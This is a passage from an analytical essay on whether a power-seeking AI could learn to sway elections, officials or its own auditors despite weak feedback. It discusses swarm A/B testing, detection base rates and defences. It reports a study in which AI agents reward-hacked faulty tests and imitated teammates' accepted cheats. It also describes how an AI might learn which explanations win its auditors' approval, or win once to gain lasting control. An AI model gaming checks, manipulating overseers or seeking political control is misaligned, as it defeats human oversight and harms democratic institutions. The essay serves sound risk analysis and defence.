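The AI could learn from small contests. Suppose a strategy adds one point to a candidate's vote share, and local election results typically differ from forecasts by 5 points. By the usual sample-size formula, the AI would need 392 races with the strategy and 392 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. An AI with many agents might be able to run a careful experiment on that scale, which no human consultant could do.

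Still, the result might not carry over to a national election, where voters know more about the candidates and opponents have more money. Adding more local races would make the local estimate more precise without making it more relevant to a national race. It would also increase the risk of exposure. If each of the 392 races in which the AI used its strategy had one chance in 500 of revealing what it was doing, the chance of at least one exposure would be 54%.

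The AI could also try to influence a few officials instead of the public. It wouldn't need an audience of millions, and it could see how the officials voted. But, like any lobbyist, it would struggle to tell whether it had changed a vote. Officials also get other advice from staff, rivals and party leaders. A short text conversation that persuades a paid survey participant may not persuade a minister who has defended the opposite position for ten years.

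This objection is much weaker when the officials are the AI's supervisors. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* mentions the risk that AI systems with harmful goals could influence the people who audit them. An auditor who approves or rejects an AI's work every day gives it frequent, visible feedback. The AI might see thousands of these decisions and could learn which explanations win approval, much as the persuasion models learned which replies changed opinions. The experiments didn't test trained auditors, who expect to be misled and can check claims against records, but auditors can't count on weak feedback to protect them.

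An AI could also try many strategies at once. If ten strategies each have an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 65%, and the AI doesn't have to know which one it will be. In practice, the strategies would probably share assumptions. Suppose they all depend on the same theory of what voters want, which has a 50% chance of being right. Each strategy has a 20% chance of working if the theory is right and no chance if it is wrong. Each still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 45%. Splitting the budget ten ways would also weaken each strategy, and one that went badly wrong could discredit the rest.

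The most serious objection is that the AI could succeed without knowing why. Politicians often win elections without knowing which leaflet or speech made the difference. Weak feedback makes it hard to learn which strategies work, but it doesn't stop a strategy from working. A useless strategy will also often be followed by a win. If one victory gave the AI lasting control, the AI would never need to find out what caused that victory.

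A plan with several steps is less likely to succeed by luck. An AI that needed to win five evenly balanced contests in a row would have a 3% chance. Even if it had learned enough to raise its chance in each contest to 60%, its overall chance would be only 8%. After each victory, it would also depend on allies whose loyalty it couldn't check.

An AI's human opponents would be no better informed. Political professionals barely beat chance at predicting which messages would persuade people, so an AI could judge politics poorly and still do better than they do. But people who defend existing arrangements often don't need to know what works. Baumgartner and colleagues found that the side that wanted no change won on most of the Washington lobbying issues they studied.

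Weak feedback therefore gives some protection against a plan that requires loyal allies and a series of national victories. It gives much less protection against an AI that needs to persuade only a few people who often make decisions about it, or that needs to win only once.

### A million small tests

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) suggest that AI might overcome the feedback problem by experimenting constantly. They define a swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities, work towards shared goals and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. They write that swarms may become "increasingly self-optimizing" and, with enough data on engagement and users' replies, might run millions of small A/B tests and spread the winning versions much faster than people could.

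The paper presents this as a forecast and reports no experiment in which a swarm got better at changing opinions. The forecast is plausible for engagement, because platforms display reactions within minutes. But reactions are a poor guide to persuasion, so a swarm that used reaction counts to improve its posts might get better only at attracting reactions.

It would also run short of viewers. Suppose 1% of people who see a post react to it, and the swarm is testing for an improvement to 1.1%. Each test compares two versions, and each version needs about 155,000 views, so a million tests would need about 310 billion. The hashtag that promoted Călin Georgescu in Romania received 73.2 million views in a week, enough for 236 tests. A swarm could use fewer views by dropping bad versions early or by looking only for large improvements. But it can't make people read faster, and opinions or votes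 would be much harder to measure than reactions.

Fake accounts would make the data worse. A swarm could exclude likes from its own accounts, but not from bots it didn't control. If other operators also ran swarms, each swarm might spend part of its effort learning what appealed to the others' bots.

Some goals do give quick and reliable feedback. Schroeder and colleagues warn that swarms could harass journalists or politicians until they withdraw from public life. It is easy to see when someone stops posting after weeks of abuse, and the abuse is a likely cause, so weak feedback offers little protection against this kind of harm.

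### When the contractors are also AI

An AI might hire other AI agents instead of people. It could read everything they wrote and give copies of the same agent the same task with different instructions to see which worked best. It couldn't do this with human contractors. But AI agents can also learn, including from each other, to meet a target without doing the work.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in how someone measures the work. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. They could report the fault, submit correct code anyway, or reward hack by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which their instructions forbade.

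Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could see their teammates' earlier code and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This may be partly because agents took acceptance as permission. When agents working alone were told that code passing the tests would be accepted, 30 out of 68 cheated.

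An AI reviewer checking the code rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Other agents can still learn how to cheat from a rejected attempt. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem, at 70% compared with 32%. The difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but warnings from honest agents held it to 12%. In a separate team experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when one teammate did, but only 12 did after one warning and two after a second. Warnings worked much less well once the automatic check had accepted the cheat.

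A political campaign gives agents a similar opportunity. If an AI rewarded its agents for signatures or friendly replies, one of them might find a way to raise the count without winning any support, and the others might copy it. This would add imitation to the multitask problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described. The cheating could also be harder to catch than in programming, where a reviewer can find it by reading the code. A sponsor looking at a list of signatures can't see how many of the signers would support the cause next month.

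But the experiments don't show how often this would happen in a campaign. Every task was a programming problem with a test that honest code couldn't pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Campaign agents can usually make some progress honestly, so they may be less likely to cheat. The cheating also didn't always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

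The choice of model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a teammate's accepted cheat. An AI that hired such agents might get more honest reports. The agents might also refuse to help with an illegitimate campaign or tell someone about it, though Vaid did not test that.

### What defenders can prove

Governments, platforms and researchers who try to stop such an AI have a measurement problem too, because they would first have to recognise its campaign. Schroeder and colleagues point out that real grassroots movements can also produce sudden bursts of similar posts, and that a swarm could learn to imitate them.

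Even an accurate detector would raise many false alarms if swarms were rare. Suppose one in 200 online movements is a swarm, and a detector flags 95% of swarms and 1% of genuine movements. Only about a third of the movements it flags will be swarms, so a platform that removed them all would silence about two genuine movements for every swarm.

Defenders who found a swarm would still find its effect as hard to estimate as that of any other covert operation. Schroeder and colleagues propose simulating swarms in artificial social networks, which could show how a swarm spreads messages and whether detectors flag it. These simulations would be less informative about persuasion, because simulated people have been poor predictors of how real people respond to messages.

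They also propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would pool evidence and publish verified reports. The reports would help regulators agree on who ran an operation and how far it spread. To estimate its effect, the observatory would also need data on what people believed or did, preferably including a comparison group. A platform could create one by leaving a swarm's posts visible only to some randomly chosen users, but deliberately exposing people to manipulation would be hard to justify.

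As with the Florida adverts, failing to find an effect wouldn't show that there was none. Schroeder and colleagues cite the finding that Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign had no detectable effect, but they note that the campaign also aimed to create distrust, and that AI could remove some of the limits on human operators.

Defenders have an advantage because they don't always need to prove an effect. A law can forbid fake accounts or undisclosed funding whether or not they change any votes, and the Romanian court relied on such breaches. An AI's supervisors can likewise forbid it to hire political contractors without permission, and act as soon as it does. Enforcing these rules requires finding out who did what, which is difficult but doesn't require knowing how the election would have gone otherwise.

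Defenders can also test their own measures with ordinary experiments. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave randomly chosen Americans a short warning before they talked with an AI trying to change their political views. The warning explained that people can instruct language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 people, the warning cut the change in opinion by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). It didn't significantly reduce general trust in AI.

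Participants read the warning just before the conversation, so the experiments don't show whether it would still work weeks later, or on people who didn't know they were talking to an AI. Researchers could test both the same way, without waiting for an election.
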